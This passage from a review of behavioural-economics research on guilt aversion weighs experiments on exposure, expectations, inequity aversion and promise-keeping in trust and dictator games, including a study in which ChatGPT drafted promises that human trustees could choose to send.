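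A week before the experiment, the students filled in questionnaires about how prone they were to guilt and shame. Those more prone to guilt cooperated more, but proneness to shame made no detectable difference. Bracht and Regner conclude that guilt from blame, rather than shame, explains the effect of exposure. Their data only partly support this. In the model, θ multiplies blame, so guilt-prone people should react more strongly to exposure, but the study found no significant evidence that they did. The best predictor of cooperation was students' answers to questions about misdeeds that nobody discovers, such as keeping the extra money when a shop gives too much change. These answers predicted cooperation whether or not the truster could see the choice, which fits a private sense of guilt at least as well as a fear of blame. Students also barely distinguished guilt from shame just after deciding,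 when their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.84.

The model also implies that exposure should matter most when the truster is confident, because a confident truster is most likely to excuse a bad result. Trusters entered 35% of the time without messages, 60% after a promise in set wording and 75% after a freely written one. Exposure had effects of 8, 13 and 8 points in these three conditions, which shows no clear trend, but groups of 48 are too small to rule one out.

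In an experiment by Steven Tadelis, which Bracht and Regner summarize, a trustee's choice stayed private, became known to the truster, or became known to everyone in the laboratory. Trustees cooperated significantly less often when the choice stayed private, but telling everyone had no more effect than telling the truster alone. Guilt from blame fits this pattern better than shame, which Tadelis associates with exposure. One would expect shame to grow with the audience, but onlookers who expected nothing from the trustee cannot feel let down by him.

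Newer and much larger evidence suggests that publicity among strangers does little to make people more generous. *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho and colleagues, 2025) reports on dictator games in which 7,978 people chose between a selfish and a generous division of money. Some chose in private, and others knew that their choice would appear online for all participants to see. *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures* (Molho, 2025), a briefing on the study, reports that publicity had a negligible effect, even on people prone to shame. The briefing also cites a 2018 meta-analysis that found a small positive association between being observed and behaving generously.

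The 20-country result is only weak evidence against guilt from blame. A recipient who knows the two options can tell from the payment which one the dictator chose, so publishing the choice mainly adds onlookers, as in Tadelis's last condition. These onlookers were anonymous strangers, and the study used pseudonyms, according to PsyPost's *New study across 20 countries suggests guilt not shame motivates generosity*. Colleagues or neighbours might have had more influence.

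Information had a clearer effect than publicity. Participants who could choose not to find out how their decision would affect the other person were less generous than those who were told. The difference was larger among people more prone to guilt than to shame, although both groups chose in private. However, guilt in this study means falling short of one's own moral standards, and nobody measured what the recipients expected. Similarly, the Jena trustees who performed when the truster could not see their choice may have wanted to avoid disappointing her, or they may have followed a rule of their own regardless of her expectations. *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games* (Cartwright, 2019) compares guilt aversion with an internalized norm of this kind and finds that the experiments to that date fit guilt aversion but provide little basis for distinguishing it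 from such a norm.

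## Do other people's expectations really cause the behaviour?

The early evidence for guilt aversion was correlational. In Charness and Dufwenberg's hidden-effort game without messages, trustees guessed how likely trusters thought performance was. The average guess was 54% among trustees who performed and 40% among those who shirked. Guilt aversion predicts such a gap, and several other experiments from those years found the same pattern.

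But each trustee supplied both the guess and the choice, and the choice may have shaped the guess. Suppose no trustee cares what anyone expects. Half of them perform because they think it is right, and half shirk. When an experimenter asks them what trusters expect, they have little to go on except their own behaviour. The performers think that most trustees are like them and that trusters know it, so they say trusters expect 60% of trustees to perform. The shirkers reason the same way and say 40%. The experimenter finds a 20-point gap between the two groups' guesses, even though θ is zero for everyone.

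People tend to assume that others think or expect what they themselves would, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. Charness and Dufwenberg pointed out that this effect could explain their own result.

### Showing people the actual expectation

An experimenter can avoid the problem by telling the decision maker what the other person actually expects. If the pairing is random, a dictator's own generosity is unrelated to how much his recipient expects. So if dictators give more when their recipients expect more, the expectation must have influenced them.

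*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007 working paper; final version 2010) reports three experiments of this kind with Scandinavian students. In a dictator game in Stockholm, each dictator divided 120 Swedish kronor (about $15) behind a screen, so that not even the experimenters knew who gave what. Each recipient had already guessed the average gift, with a prize for the closest guess, and the dictator read their recipient's guess before deciding. In a trust game in Bergen, a truster could send 50 Norwegian kroner (about $8), which grew to 250, and the trustee chose how much to return. The third experiment was the hidden-effort game with its payoffs converted into kroner.

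| Game | Pairs analysed | Average expectation | Average behaviour | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | 32% of the money | 24% | −0.075 |
| Trust game | 88 | 41% of the money | 43% | 0.085 |
| Hidden effort | 44 | 43% of trustees perform | 61% | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the hidden-effort game, the guesses that performers read averaged 42% and those that shirkers read averaged 46%, so the gap that Charness and Dufwenberg found was absent.

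The samples are small, and 44 pairs are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.2. But the pooled average of the three results is about −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.13. If expectations affected the average student in these games, the effect was weak. Ellingsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest that false consensus may have produced the earlier findings.

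### Objections to the method

A recipient who knows that the dictator will read her guess has a reason to exaggerate it, especially if she thinks dictators are prone to guilt. The dictator would know this and have little reason to believe her. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore did not tell recipients what would happen to their guesses, and paid them for accuracy.

*Surprising Gifts* (Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner, 2015) objects that this secrecy can itself make dictators suspicious. A dictator who learns that the experimenters have withheld something from the recipient may wonder what they are withholding from him. He may also think the guess is too high, as the average guess was in the Stockholm game. However, such doubts can remove the correlation between guesses and gifts only if dictators ignore the guesses, or at least the high ones. If every dictator discounted the guess by a third,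 gifts would still rise with it.

Khalmetski and colleagues also devised a partial remedy. Recipients in Cologne made their guesses before being told that the guesses might be passed on. Everyone then learned the full rules, and each recipient, who could no longer change her guess, decided whether a new dictator could base his gift on it. Of the 90 recipients, 88 agreed, and each was paid €2.50 for doing so. The correlation between guesses and gifts was 0.05, again indistinguishable from zero, so suspicion about hidden information probably didn't keep it low in the earlier studies.

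Dictators do seem to give more or less depending on what recipients find out afterwards. In another experiment by the same researchers, with €10 to divide, every dictator saw the recipient's guess, but only some recipients learned that he would see it. Dictators gave €1.68 on average when the recipient knew this and €1.01 when she did not. Guilt from blame could explain the difference. A recipient who does not know that the dictator saw her guess may think he gave little because he didn't know what she expected, and blame him less.

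### People who like to surprise

A correlation near zero may also mean that people respond to expectations in opposite directions. Khalmetski and colleagues add a second motive alongside simple guilt: the pleasure of giving someone more than they expected. They also assume that a recipient has in mind a range of possible gifts, some more likely than others, rather than a single amount. Any gift is then a pleasant surprise compared with the smaller amounts she thought possible and a disappointment compared with the larger ones.

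Let q be the probability that she gave to getting less than the dictator currently plans to give. One more dollar adds to the pleasant surprise with weight s, his taste for surprising people, and reduces the disappointment with weight θ. To him it is worth

s × q + θ × (1 − q).

| Dictator | Pessimistic recipient (q = 0.75) | Optimistic recipient (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt-averse: θ = 0.8, s = 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
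| Surprise-seeking: θ = 0.2, s = 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A guilt-averse dictator who values keeping the dollar at 0.5 gives it only to the optimist. A surprise-seeker who values keeping it the same amount gives it only to the pessimist, because the optimist already expects most of what he could give her.

To look for the two types, Khalmetski and colleagues had 191 students in Frankfurt fill in a menu of gifts. Each dictator had €14 and wrote down a gift for each of 19 levels of the recipient's guess, and the experimenters paid out the gift listed for the recipient's real guess. Across pairs, the correlation between real guesses and gifts was −0.02, much as in Stockholm. Within their own menus, however, 54% of dictators varied their gifts systematically with the guess, compared with about 4% in simulations with random gifts. Some 38% of dictators gave more when the recipient expected more, by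 an average of 58 cents for each extra euro expected, and 16% gave less, by 53 cents.

The opposite types explain only part of the missing correlation. Guilt-averse dictators outnumbered surprise-seekers by more than two to one, so average gifts should still have risen with the guess, by about 13 cents per euro counting only the dictators with a clear pattern. When Khalmetski and colleagues re-matched dictators and recipients at random 10,000 times, the average correlation was 0.10. An experimenter would need about 780 pairs for a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation that weak, and the largest of the Scandinavian experiments had 88. Many people respond to expectations but the average response is small, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest.

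The menus also confirm the false consensus effect. After filling them in, dictators estimated the recipients' average guess. Across dictators, this estimate had a correlation of 0.44 with the gift each had written down for a guess of that size. An experimenter who had asked these students for their second-order beliefs, as the early studies did, would have found strong apparent support for guilt aversion.

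A menu of 19 possible guesses may encourage people to vary their answers, although a 2017 experiment by Charles Bellemare, Alexander Sebald and Sigrid Suetens found that trustees who filled in a menu behaved much like trustees who made a single decision. The label "surprise-seeking" also calls for caution, because a dictator who gives less to someone who expects more may want to surprise people or may find her hopes presumptuous. Either motive would make giving fall as expectations rise.

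### What people pay to avoid guilt

In 2011, Bellemare, Sebald and Martin Strobel estimated people's willingness to pay to avoid letting others down, using both the beliefs people stated and the beliefs that an equilibrium would require. Khalmetski and colleagues assume in part of their analysis that a purely guilt-averse dictator would pay at most €2 to spare someone €1 of disappointment, which they consider well in line with the 2011 estimates.

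Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023), in *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games*, estimated the price with a similar statistical model in Lyon. By their count, trust and dictator games account for 77% of published experiments on guilt aversion, so they designed four new games with three players. A starts with 170 units, B with 100 and C with 30, and ten units are worth €1. A can give B 25 units, which come from A's own money or C's, depending on the game. B then passes on either all 25 or only 5, keeping the other 20. The units B passes on double in value and go to either A or C, which also depends on the game. Compared with passing on 5, passing on all 25 costs B 20 units and gives the receiver 40 more.

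Each B filled in a menu with four lines, one for each level of confidence that another player might have in him. Averaged over the games, the 96 people in this role answered as follows:

| Pattern | Share |
|---|---|
| Always kept the 20 units | 57% |
| Passed on everything once the other player expected enough | 26% |
| Passed on everything only when the other player expected little | 6% |
| Always passed on everything | 5% |
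| Any other pattern | 6% |

The estimated price of 0.31 units for each unit of let-down avoided is an average across a minority who would pay considerably more and a majority who would pay little or nothing. Keeping the money saves B 20 units and lets the other player down by at most 40, so he needs a θ above 0.5 to pass it on, even when that player is certain that he will. A B with a θ of 0.31 would therefore keep the money on every line.

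More surprisingly, in some conditions B responded to the expectation of a player whose money was not at stake, such as C's expectation of how B would treat A. Under simple guilt, B cannot let that player down, because that player's payoff does not depend on B's choice. The guilt-averse pattern was still about as common as in the other conditions. In the game where A invests her own money and gets the return, moving the expectation from nobody to everybody made B roughly 20 percentage points more likely to pass on everything, whether the expectation was A's or the bystander's.

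Attanasi and colleagues conclude that people want to live up to what others believe they will do, even when a third person bears the consequences. The samples were too small to rule out moderate differences between the games, but the bystander result is hard to reconcile with the standard definition of let-down. The result would make sense if B took an expectation as a hint about the proper thing to do.

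### Inequity aversion and reciprocity

A trustee may also share because he dislikes unequal payoffs or wants to return a kindness. In the best-known model of inequity aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, a person's utility is

own payoff − a × (amount by which the other is ahead) − b × (amount by which the other is behind).

People usually mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so a is at least as large as b, and b is below 1. In the original game between Ann and Bob, sharing is worth 2 to Bob and grabbing is worth 4 − 4b, so he shares if b is above 0.5, whatever Ann expects.

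Under reciprocity, Bob has less reason to share when Ann's expectation that he will share is higher, whereas under guilt he has more. Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2025) model this for the same game in *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game*. If Ann trusts Bob and thinks he will share with probability α, she expects him to end up with 4 − 2α. If she keeps her dollar, he gets 1. They measure her kindness in trusting him from the midpoint between these two amounts, which makes it 1.5 − α. Her kindness is therefore 1 if she thinks Bob has an even chance of sharing, but only 0.5 if she is certain he will.

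An experimenter can thus separate the motives by changing what the truster expects. Changing the truster's payoffs while leaving the trustee's alone also helps.

| Trustee's motive | If the truster expects more | If the truster's payoffs double |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt aversion | Shares more | Shares more |
| Reciprocity | Shares less | Shares more |
| Inequity aversion | No change | Shares less |

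The right-hand column assumes that beliefs stay the same. Doubling the truster's payoffs doubles both the let-down a guilt-averse trustee can cause and the amount a reciprocal trustee can give back. But if the truster also starts out richer, sharing now leaves an inequity-averse trustee with less than the truster.

### Doubling the truster's stakes

In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2024) ran this test with 128 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. Half played a trust game with equal starting positions, and the other half played one in which the truster's payoffs were twice as large. Everyone played eight rounds, each with a new partner.

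| What happens | Equal game: truster, trustee | Doubled game: truster, trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Truster stays out | €4, €4 | €8, €4 |
| Truster trusts, trustee shares | €8, €8 | €16, €8 |
| Truster trusts, trustee takes | €0, €11 | €0, €11 |
| **Share of trustees' choices to share** | **44.1%** | **20.3%** |

Trusters expected this and chose to trust 14.1% of the time, down from 34.4%. Stringhi concludes that trustees share mainly out of a preference for equality rather than guilt.

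The fall is large and statistically clear, but how strongly it counts against guilt aversion depends on what trustees believed. Stringhi argues that guilt predicts more sharing in the doubled game whatever the beliefs. By forward induction, a truster's decision to trust reveals that she thinks sharing is at least 50% likely, so she expects at least €8 (half of €16) in the doubled game and at most €8 in the equal one. But when asked, trustees thought on average that trusters put the chance of sharing at only 35% in the equal game and 20% in the doubled one. A trustee who takes the money would then let the truster down by €2.80 in the equal game and €3.20 in the doubled game, so guilt predicts only slightly more sharing in the doubled game. (Trustees stated these beliefs without knowing whether their partner had trusted them, and might have given higher figures if they had known.) Still, guilt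 alone cannot explain why sharing fell by half.

Inequity aversion alone does not fit either. In the doubled game, sharing is worth 8 − 8a to the trustee and taking is worth 11 − 11b, so he shares only if 11b is above 3 + 8a. If a is at least as large as b, then b must be above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. On their usual assumptions nobody should have shared, yet trustees shared in a fifth of their choices. The trustees may have made mistakes or had some other motive. Stringhi also found a correlation of 0.45 between trustees' second-order beliefs and their choices, which inequity aversion does not predict. But trustees reported these beliefs about their own partners, so false consensus could explain the correlation here as well.

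The Lyon games support part of Stringhi's conclusion. In those games too, people were more likely to keep the money on every line when it would have gone to the richest player than when it would have gone to the poorest. But a minority of similar size responded to expectations in both cases. Resentment at being behind seems to be an additional motive, which can easily outweigh guilt when the truster is much better off. In the original hidden-effort game, the two players' average payoffs from cooperation are equal, so there is less inequality to resent.

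### Recovering trustees' motives

Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues tried to identify each trustee's motive. They asked 160 trustees to imagine that they had taken all €4 in Ann and Bob's game and could now give some of it back. Each trustee wrote down an amount for each of 11 levels of the truster's confidence, from 0% to 100%. A trustee motivated by guilt gives back more as the truster's confidence rises, one motivated by reciprocity gives back less, and one who cares only about the final division gives back the same amount at every level.

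| Pattern that fits the trustee best | Trustees |
|---|---|
| Rising: guilt prevails | 88 (55%) |
| Falling: reciprocity prevails | 26 (16%) |
| Falling, then rising | 8 (5%) |
| The same positive amount throughout | 14 (9%) |
| Nothing throughout | 24 (15%) |

The guilt-averse share is about twice as large as in Lyon, and well above the 38% in Frankfurt. This may be partly because the answers were hypothetical, so the trustees gave up no money. The answers were still somewhat related to behaviour. When trustees played the game for money and nobody else saw their answers, 44% of those the model predicted would share did so, compared with 14% of those it predicted would take the money. The average amount a trustee offered to pay back had almost no relation to whether he shared. The way that amount changed with the truster's confidence was more informative.

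In half the pairs, the truster saw the trustee's answers before they played, and the trustee knew this. Trusters were 50 percentage points more likely to trust a partner whose answers showed strong guilt aversion than one whose answers did not. Strongly guilt-averse trustees were also 46 points more likely to share. The theory predicts this coordination when the truster knows the trustee's θ.

To test whether expectations cause sharing, it is more useful to compare strongly guilt-averse trustees whose partners had seen their answers with those whose partners had not. Disclosure raised their estimates of the truster's confidence by 21 points on average, and they shared 23 points more often. This is consistent with expectations causing sharing, but the difference in sharing is only weakly significant (p = 0.09). Disclosure may also have increased sharing because trustees wanted to act consistently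 with the considerate answers their partners had seen.

### Guilt or an internalized norm

Work since 2019 has only partly changed Cartwright's conclusion that the experiments hardly distinguish guilt aversion from an internalized norm. Someone who follows a fixed rule, such as "always repay trust", gives the same answer on every line of a menu. About a quarter of the people in Lyon and more than half of those who answered the payback questions changed their answers between lines. A fixed rule also does not easily explain why sharing by Stringhi's trustees halved when only the truster's payoffs had changed.

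A more flexible norm is harder to dismiss. Some people may want to do whatever is customary, and treat other people's expectations as evidence of what that is. They would respond to a menu much as guilt-averse people do, but they would also respond to a bystander's expectation, which guilt-averse people in the standard model would not. The Lyon result has therefore made this explanation more plausible than it was in 2019. But one stranger's guess is weak evidence of what is customary, and it would be odd for people who care only about custom to adjust to it so readily. Settling this would require an experiment that changes what one person expects without changing anyone's view of the right thing to do. Promises are the most natural way to raise someone's expectations, but they usually change both.

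## Promises: keeping one's word or meeting expectations?

A trustee who promises to perform gives the truster a reason to expect more from him and also gives his word, and either could explain why he then performs. On the expectations account, he performs because he would feel guilty about letting her down, and the promise matters only because it raised her expectations. On the commitment account, he performs because he dislikes breaking his word, whatever she expects.

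Keeping one's word and meeting expectations can lead to different choices in the hidden-effort game, where shirking pays the trustee $4 more than performing. A guilt-averse trustee with a θ of 0.5 performs only if he thinks the truster's confidence that he will perform is above 0.8, so a promise can change his decision by raising his estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose instead that he has a fixed cost c of breaking his word. He then keeps a promise if c is above $4, even if the truster never believed him. The guilt-averse trustee would perform even if someone else had raised the truster's expectations, but he could also get out of his promise by persuading her not to count on it.

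### Messages in the hidden-effort game

In some sessions, Charness and Dufwenberg let each trustee write a message to the truster before she decided whether to enter.

| Payoff to each player if the truster stays out | Trustees who performed, without and with messages | Pairs in which the truster entered and the trustee performed, without and with messages |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 44%, 67% | 20%, 50% |
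| $7 | 25%, 49% | 8%, 31% |

In further sessions with the $5 payoff, trusters wrote to trustees instead. This did not increase cooperation; 39% of the trustees performed, and 26% of the pairs reached the good outcome.

Charness and Dufwenberg then sorted the trustees' messages into promises and non-promises, counting any statement of intent to perform as a promise. Across both payoff versions, 79% of trustees performed after a promise and 33% without one. The gap was much smaller in the $5 version alone (75% against 56%). One trustee wrote "You have my word" and shirked, while another wrote only "Stay IN, I really need the money" and performed.

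Trustees chose what to write, so those who already meant to perform may have been more willing to promise. But this selection alone would not change the overall share of trustees who performed. Over both versions, 34% performed without messages and 57% when they could write.

Charness and Dufwenberg favour the expectations account. They argue against a fixed aversion to lying on the grounds that poker players bluff without remorse because nobody at the table expects the truth. They also compared trustees who could write a message with trustees who could only receive one. For a given guess about what trusters expected, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they performed, although an aversion to lying could have affected only the first group. But the comparison included just 88 trustees, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

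Some of their other averages fit poorly with the expectations account. When trusters wrote the messages, trustees' average guess about trusters' confidence was about 58%, up from 46% without messages, yet no more trustees performed. Trustees who had made a promise guessed 63% on average, against 55% for those who could have made one but did not. In the model, a rise from 55% to 63% lowers the threshold for θ from 0.73 to 0.63. Only trustees with a θ in that narrow range would change their minds, which is hard to reconcile with a 46-point gap in performance. However, the guesses may understate the effect of promises, because trustees guessed the average confidence of all the trusters who entered, not that of the partner who had read their message.

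### Switching partners

To separate the promise from the expectation, an experimenter needs trusters who have received a promise, but not from the person who decides their payoff. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to produce them without deceiving anyone:

1. Two students exchange messages, knowing that one of them will become the dictator but not which one.
2. The computer picks the dictator, who will choose between performing and shirking, with the trustee's payoffs from the hidden-effort game in euros.
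3. In half of the pairs, the computer swaps the recipient for one from another pair. The dictator learns of the swap and can read the new recipient's earlier conversation. The recipient never finds out.

A recipient who has received a promise has the same expectations whether or not a swap takes place, and the dictator knows this. If he cares only about her expectations, he should treat another student's promise like his own, but if he cares about keeping his word, he has no obligation to a new recipient because he made her no promise.

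Vanberg ran the experiment with 192 students in Jena, who played eight rounds with changing partners. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) later used the same device with 226 students in Rome, but in the original trust game, where only the trustee can send a message. The table covers people who had promised to perform. The belief is their average estimate of how confident the other person was that they would perform, given on a five-point scale and converted to percentages.

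| The promiser decides for | Jena: belief | Jena: performed | Rome: belief | Rome: performed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who received the promise | 80% | 73% | 70% | 74% |
| Someone who received another person's promise | 76% | 54% | 67% | 70% |
| Someone who received no promise | 62% | 52% | 54% | 59% |

In Jena, performance fell by 19 points when dictators no longer faced the person they had made the promise to, although they thought the new recipient expected about as much. When another student had made the recipient a promise, dictators' belief about what the recipient expected rose by 14 points, but their behavior barely changed. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their word. He adds that they may still be avoiding guilt, but over breaking an obligation rather than disappointing someone's hopes.

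In the Rome data, by contrast, trustees were about as likely to honour another person's promise as their own, and less likely to perform for a truster who had received no promise. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues take this as support for the expectations account.

The Jena result is firmer than the Rome result. The 11-point drop in Rome between the last two rows is significant in a comparison of session averages (p = 0.04), but a simple comparison of the two groups of about 100 decisions gives a p-value of about 0.10. The Rome data also do not rule out some effect of commitment, because the 4-point difference between the first two rows has a margin of error of about 10 points either way if the decisions are treated as independent.

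Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments studied different things. In Jena, both students could promise to perform if chosen, so their exchange resembled a mutual agreement. People may honour agreements for their own sake but keep one-sided promises because of the expectations those promises raise. An earlier experiment by the same team with Francesco Passarelli stayed close to Vanberg's game and also supported the commitment explanation, which is consistent with this suggestion. But the Jena and Rome experiments also used different student populations, and nobody has yet run both versions in one place.

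### Keeping the promise and changing the odds

A swapped dictator in Jena has made no promise to the person in front of him. As Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, point out, the design therefore cannot show whether expectations matter to someone who *has* made a promise to the person concerned. Their own experiment, with 280 students in Los Angeles, leaves the promise in place and changes how much the recipient can hope for:

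1. The dictator writes a message. The recipient then leaves, in which case each gets $2, or stays.
2. Both learn whether the odds that the dictator will be able to pay her anything are 5/6 or 1/6.
3. Only the dictator learns whether he can in fact pay. If he can, he starts with $14 and chooses how much to give up, to a maximum of $4. Each dollar he gives up brings her $3.

When the dictator has only a 1/6 chance of being able to pay, the recipient has little reason to expect money, so he disappoints her less if he turns out to be able to pay and keeps everything. At either set of odds, she learns at the end whether he could have paid, so he cannot pass off a refusal as bad luck. Each dictator stated what he would do at both odds, so the same person's choices can be compared after the same message.

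Dictators who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average with good odds and $6.48 with bad ones, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). The corresponding differences were not significant among dictators who had written something else or nothing.

Ederer and Stremitzer explain this with conditional guilt aversion, the hypothesis that expectations weigh on an agent only, or mainly, when its own promise supports them. In its simplest form, the dictator's utility is

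own payoff − μ × θ × let-down

where μ is 1 if he made the recipient a promise and 0 if he did not. They measure the let-down against what she expects after both players have learned the odds, since her expectation before that point is the same in either case. Each dollar he gives up spares her $3 of let-down, so a promiser with a θ above 1/3 gives her exactly what she expects. Without a promise, μ is 0 and he keeps everything. Many dictators chose amounts in between, so Ederer and Stremitzer also allow guilt to grow faster than the let-down. A promiser then stops somewhat short of the expectation, because the last few dollars of let-down hardly trouble him.

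This model would explain Vanberg's result without any separate preference for keeping one's word. In Jena, a dictator would have felt guilty about disappointing his own partner, because he had made her a promise, but not about disappointing a new recipient, to whom he had promised nothing. The Rome result fits the model less well. Trustees there performed more often for strangers whose expectations came from another person's promise, and under strict conditional guilt aversion those expectations should have had no effect.

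The Los Angeles data give only moderate support to the idea that expectations matter only after a promise. In a regression that compares each person's choices with their own other choices, good odds added about 59 cents to the payment after a promise, 30 cents after other messages and 26 cents after silence. The effect therefore seems smaller without a promise, but not absent. Promises differ significantly from silence (p = 0.04) but not from other messages (p = 0.12). Ederer and Stremitzer also caution that they randomized the odds but not the promises. People who are already sensitive to expectations may be more likely to promise, in which case the promise would not be what makes them sensitive.

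The effect is also small relative to the change in expectations. Promisers thought recipients expected $7.18 with good odds and $1.28 with bad odds. That $5.90 difference changed the payment by 60 cents, or about 10 cents per dollar. The figure was about 13 cents per euro in the gift menus that Khalmetski and colleagues used in Frankfurt, where nobody had promised anything. With bad odds, promisers also gave about $5 more than they thought recipients expected, which guilt about letting them down cannot explain.

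Part of the reason may be that dictators had a different expectation in mind. A recipient with odds of 1/6 expects little money, but she may still expect the dictator to keep his promise *if he can*. Promisers thought recipients would expect nearly as much from a dictator who was able to pay when the odds were bad as when they were good. Ederer and Stremitzer acknowledge that dictators could feel guilty about disappointing this expectation instead, in which case the odds would barely affect their guilt.

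Dictators who promised gave $2.16 more on average than those who did not, more than three times the effect of the odds. Ederer and Stremitzer describe this gap as a mixture of self-selection, commitment and expectations. In their regression, the gap is about $0.90 to $1.40 when the same person promises in one round and not in another, so self-selection may account for roughly half of the $2.16. The rest is still larger than the effect of the odds, although some of it may arise because people promise in rounds when they already feel generous.

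### Promises that never arrive

Ederer and Stremitzer argue that proving people have an independent preference for keeping their word would require an experiment that varies the commitment while the recipient expects nothing. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, had already run a close version of this experiment with 108 pairs in Tilburg. Trustees in the hidden-effort game wrote a message, knowing that the truster had an even chance of receiving it. Both players then learned whether the truster would get the message or an empty sheet.

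| What the trustee wrote | Performed if the truster received it | Performed if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| A promise | 20 of 34 (59%) | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Something else, or nothing | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

A promise that the truster never reads cannot raise her expectations. In a 2012 study by Ismayilov and Potters, trustees whose messages were not delivered gave the same average estimate of the truster's confidence whether or not they had promised to cooperate. Yet 39% of those who had promised cooperated, compared with 11% of those who had not. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that a promise binds the person who makes it regardless of its effect on the other person.

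The obvious alternative explanation is that more trustworthy people write more promises. Ismayilov and Potters replied that this could not work unless people minded breaking a promise. If they did not mind breaking an undelivered one, everyone would do best to write a promise, since it would make the truster more likely to enter if it was delivered. This reply assumes that trustees plan their messages that carefully, and Ismayilov and Potters seem to have soon become dissatisfied with it. According to Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, they argue in their revised 2016 article that promises do not make people more trustworthy and that one type of person is more likely to send them. The Rome data contain a similar pattern. Among trustees facing a truster who had received no promise from anyone, 59% of those who had promised someone else performed, compared with 39% of those who had not.

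In Tilburg, delivering the message to the truster raised performance by 20 percentage points among trustees who had made a promise and by 34 among the rest. Neither account predicts this, since delivery should make no difference on the commitment account and should matter only for promises on the expectations account. Ismayilov and Potters suggest that contact of any kind makes the truster seem less of a stranger. Even among trustees who had left the sheet blank, four of seven performed when the truster received it and none of seven when she did not, though these numbers are far too small to support a conclusion.

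If promises only identify trustworthy people, they should become less reliable when almost everyone makes them. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, let trusters ask for a promise. Most did, and nearly all trustees then gave one. Trusters were more likely to believe promises they had asked for, but trustees who promised on request were no more trustworthy than those who volunteered a promise.

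### Promises written by ChatGPT

With a language model, making a promise takes even less effort. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, had ChatGPT write promises for the trustee in the hidden-effort game. They mixed these with promises that people had written in the 2006 experiment and asked 99 people in Britain to tell them apart. The average score was 3.2 out of 6, compared with the 3 expected from guessing.

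They then ran the game online with 1,082 participants and payoffs in pounds. Some trustees could not send a message, some could write their own, and some could either write their own or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. In the last group, both players knew that the ready-made promises were available.

| | No messages | Own words only | Own words or ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees who promised | – | 56% | 82% |
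| Trustees who performed | 46% | 66% | 76% |
| Trusters who entered | 42% | 56% | 51% |
| Pairs in which both cooperated | 19% | 39% | 42% |
| Promisers who performed | – | 79% | 78% |
| Trusters' average estimate, after a promise, of how many trustees perform | – | 63% | 57% |

With ChatGPT's help, trustees made many more promises and kept them just as often, but trusters' belief in those promises fell from 63% to 57%, a difference that is only borderline significant (p = 0.058). Trusters were wrong to become more doubtful, since they already underestimated how often promises were kept. They also became suspicious of trustees who sent no message. Only 9 of the 32 trusters who received no message in the ChatGPT group entered, perhaps because a trustee who didn't make a promise when it took only a click seemed less trustworthy.

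In an experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues, trustees kept 78% of the promises they picked from ChatGPT's menu and 79% of those they wrote themselves. The researchers had expected less trustworthy people to leave the promising to ChatGPT so that they would feel less guilty about breaking their word, but this did not happen. ChatGPT only supplied the words and the person still made the promise, so the result is not evidence about promises that an AI agent makes on its own behalf.

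The steady 78% is also evidence against the idea that promises only identify trustworthy people. If they did, the rate should have fallen when the menu added promisers who would not have promised in their own words. More likely, some of these people performed because they had promised. But the menu offered only promises to perform, which may also have suggested to trustees that performing was the normal thing to do. Trustees who made no promise also performed more often when the menu was there (64% against 49%), although this group had only 33 people and the difference is not significant.

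The experiment does not settle whether trustees kept their promises because of trusters' expectations or because of a commitment to their word. Trusters' confidence after a promise fell when trustees could use ChatGPT's messages, but trustees did not notice. They estimated that confidence at 61% when they had to write their own messages and at 63% when they could use ChatGPT's. A guilt-averse trustee acts on his estimate, so both accounts predict that he would keep his promises as often as before. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter would have to tell trustees that trusters discount promises from the menu. Guilt-averse trustees should then break more of those promises, while trustees who care about their word should not.

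### Excuses and regret

People may also keep promises because they do not want others to see them break one. This would be a form of guilt from blame if the promiser fears what the disappointed person will think, and a concern for reputation if he worries about onlookers. The 2006 experimenters could in principle have linked messages to choices. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that a double-blind repetition, which prevents this, produced data statistically indistinguishable from the original. Worry about the experimenter's opinion therefore does not explain why messages worked.

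Grubiak (2025), in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, tested whether people keep promises because they care about their partner's opinion of them. The experiment gave some participants an excuse for breaking a promise. Pairs could promise each other to choose £6 each over £10 for themselves and nothing for the other. To earn the choice, a participant first had to count digits in a series of grids. If time ran out, the computer picked one of the two divisions at random. In one condition everyone had five minutes, far more than anybody needed, so a selfish outcome was almost certainly deliberate. In the other, the computer could interrupt at any second, so the partner could not tell a broken promise from bad luck.

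Promise-keeping was high without the excuse, but a significant number of people broke their promises when they had it. Cooperation was still higher than in sessions without promises. Grubiak found no sign that people avoided the choice by deliberately working slowly. Doing so would have let the computer take over and given them an even chance of the £10 with a clear conscience.

These results suggest that some people keep promises for the sake of appearances and others keep them even when nobody could blame them for not doing so. Earlier studies tested whether it matters that others can observe a broken promise and found no effect or mixed effects, but Grubiak cites two from 2023 that did find an effect. Simple guilt and a fixed cost of lying each predict that having an excuse makes no difference to behaviour, so neither can be the only motive.

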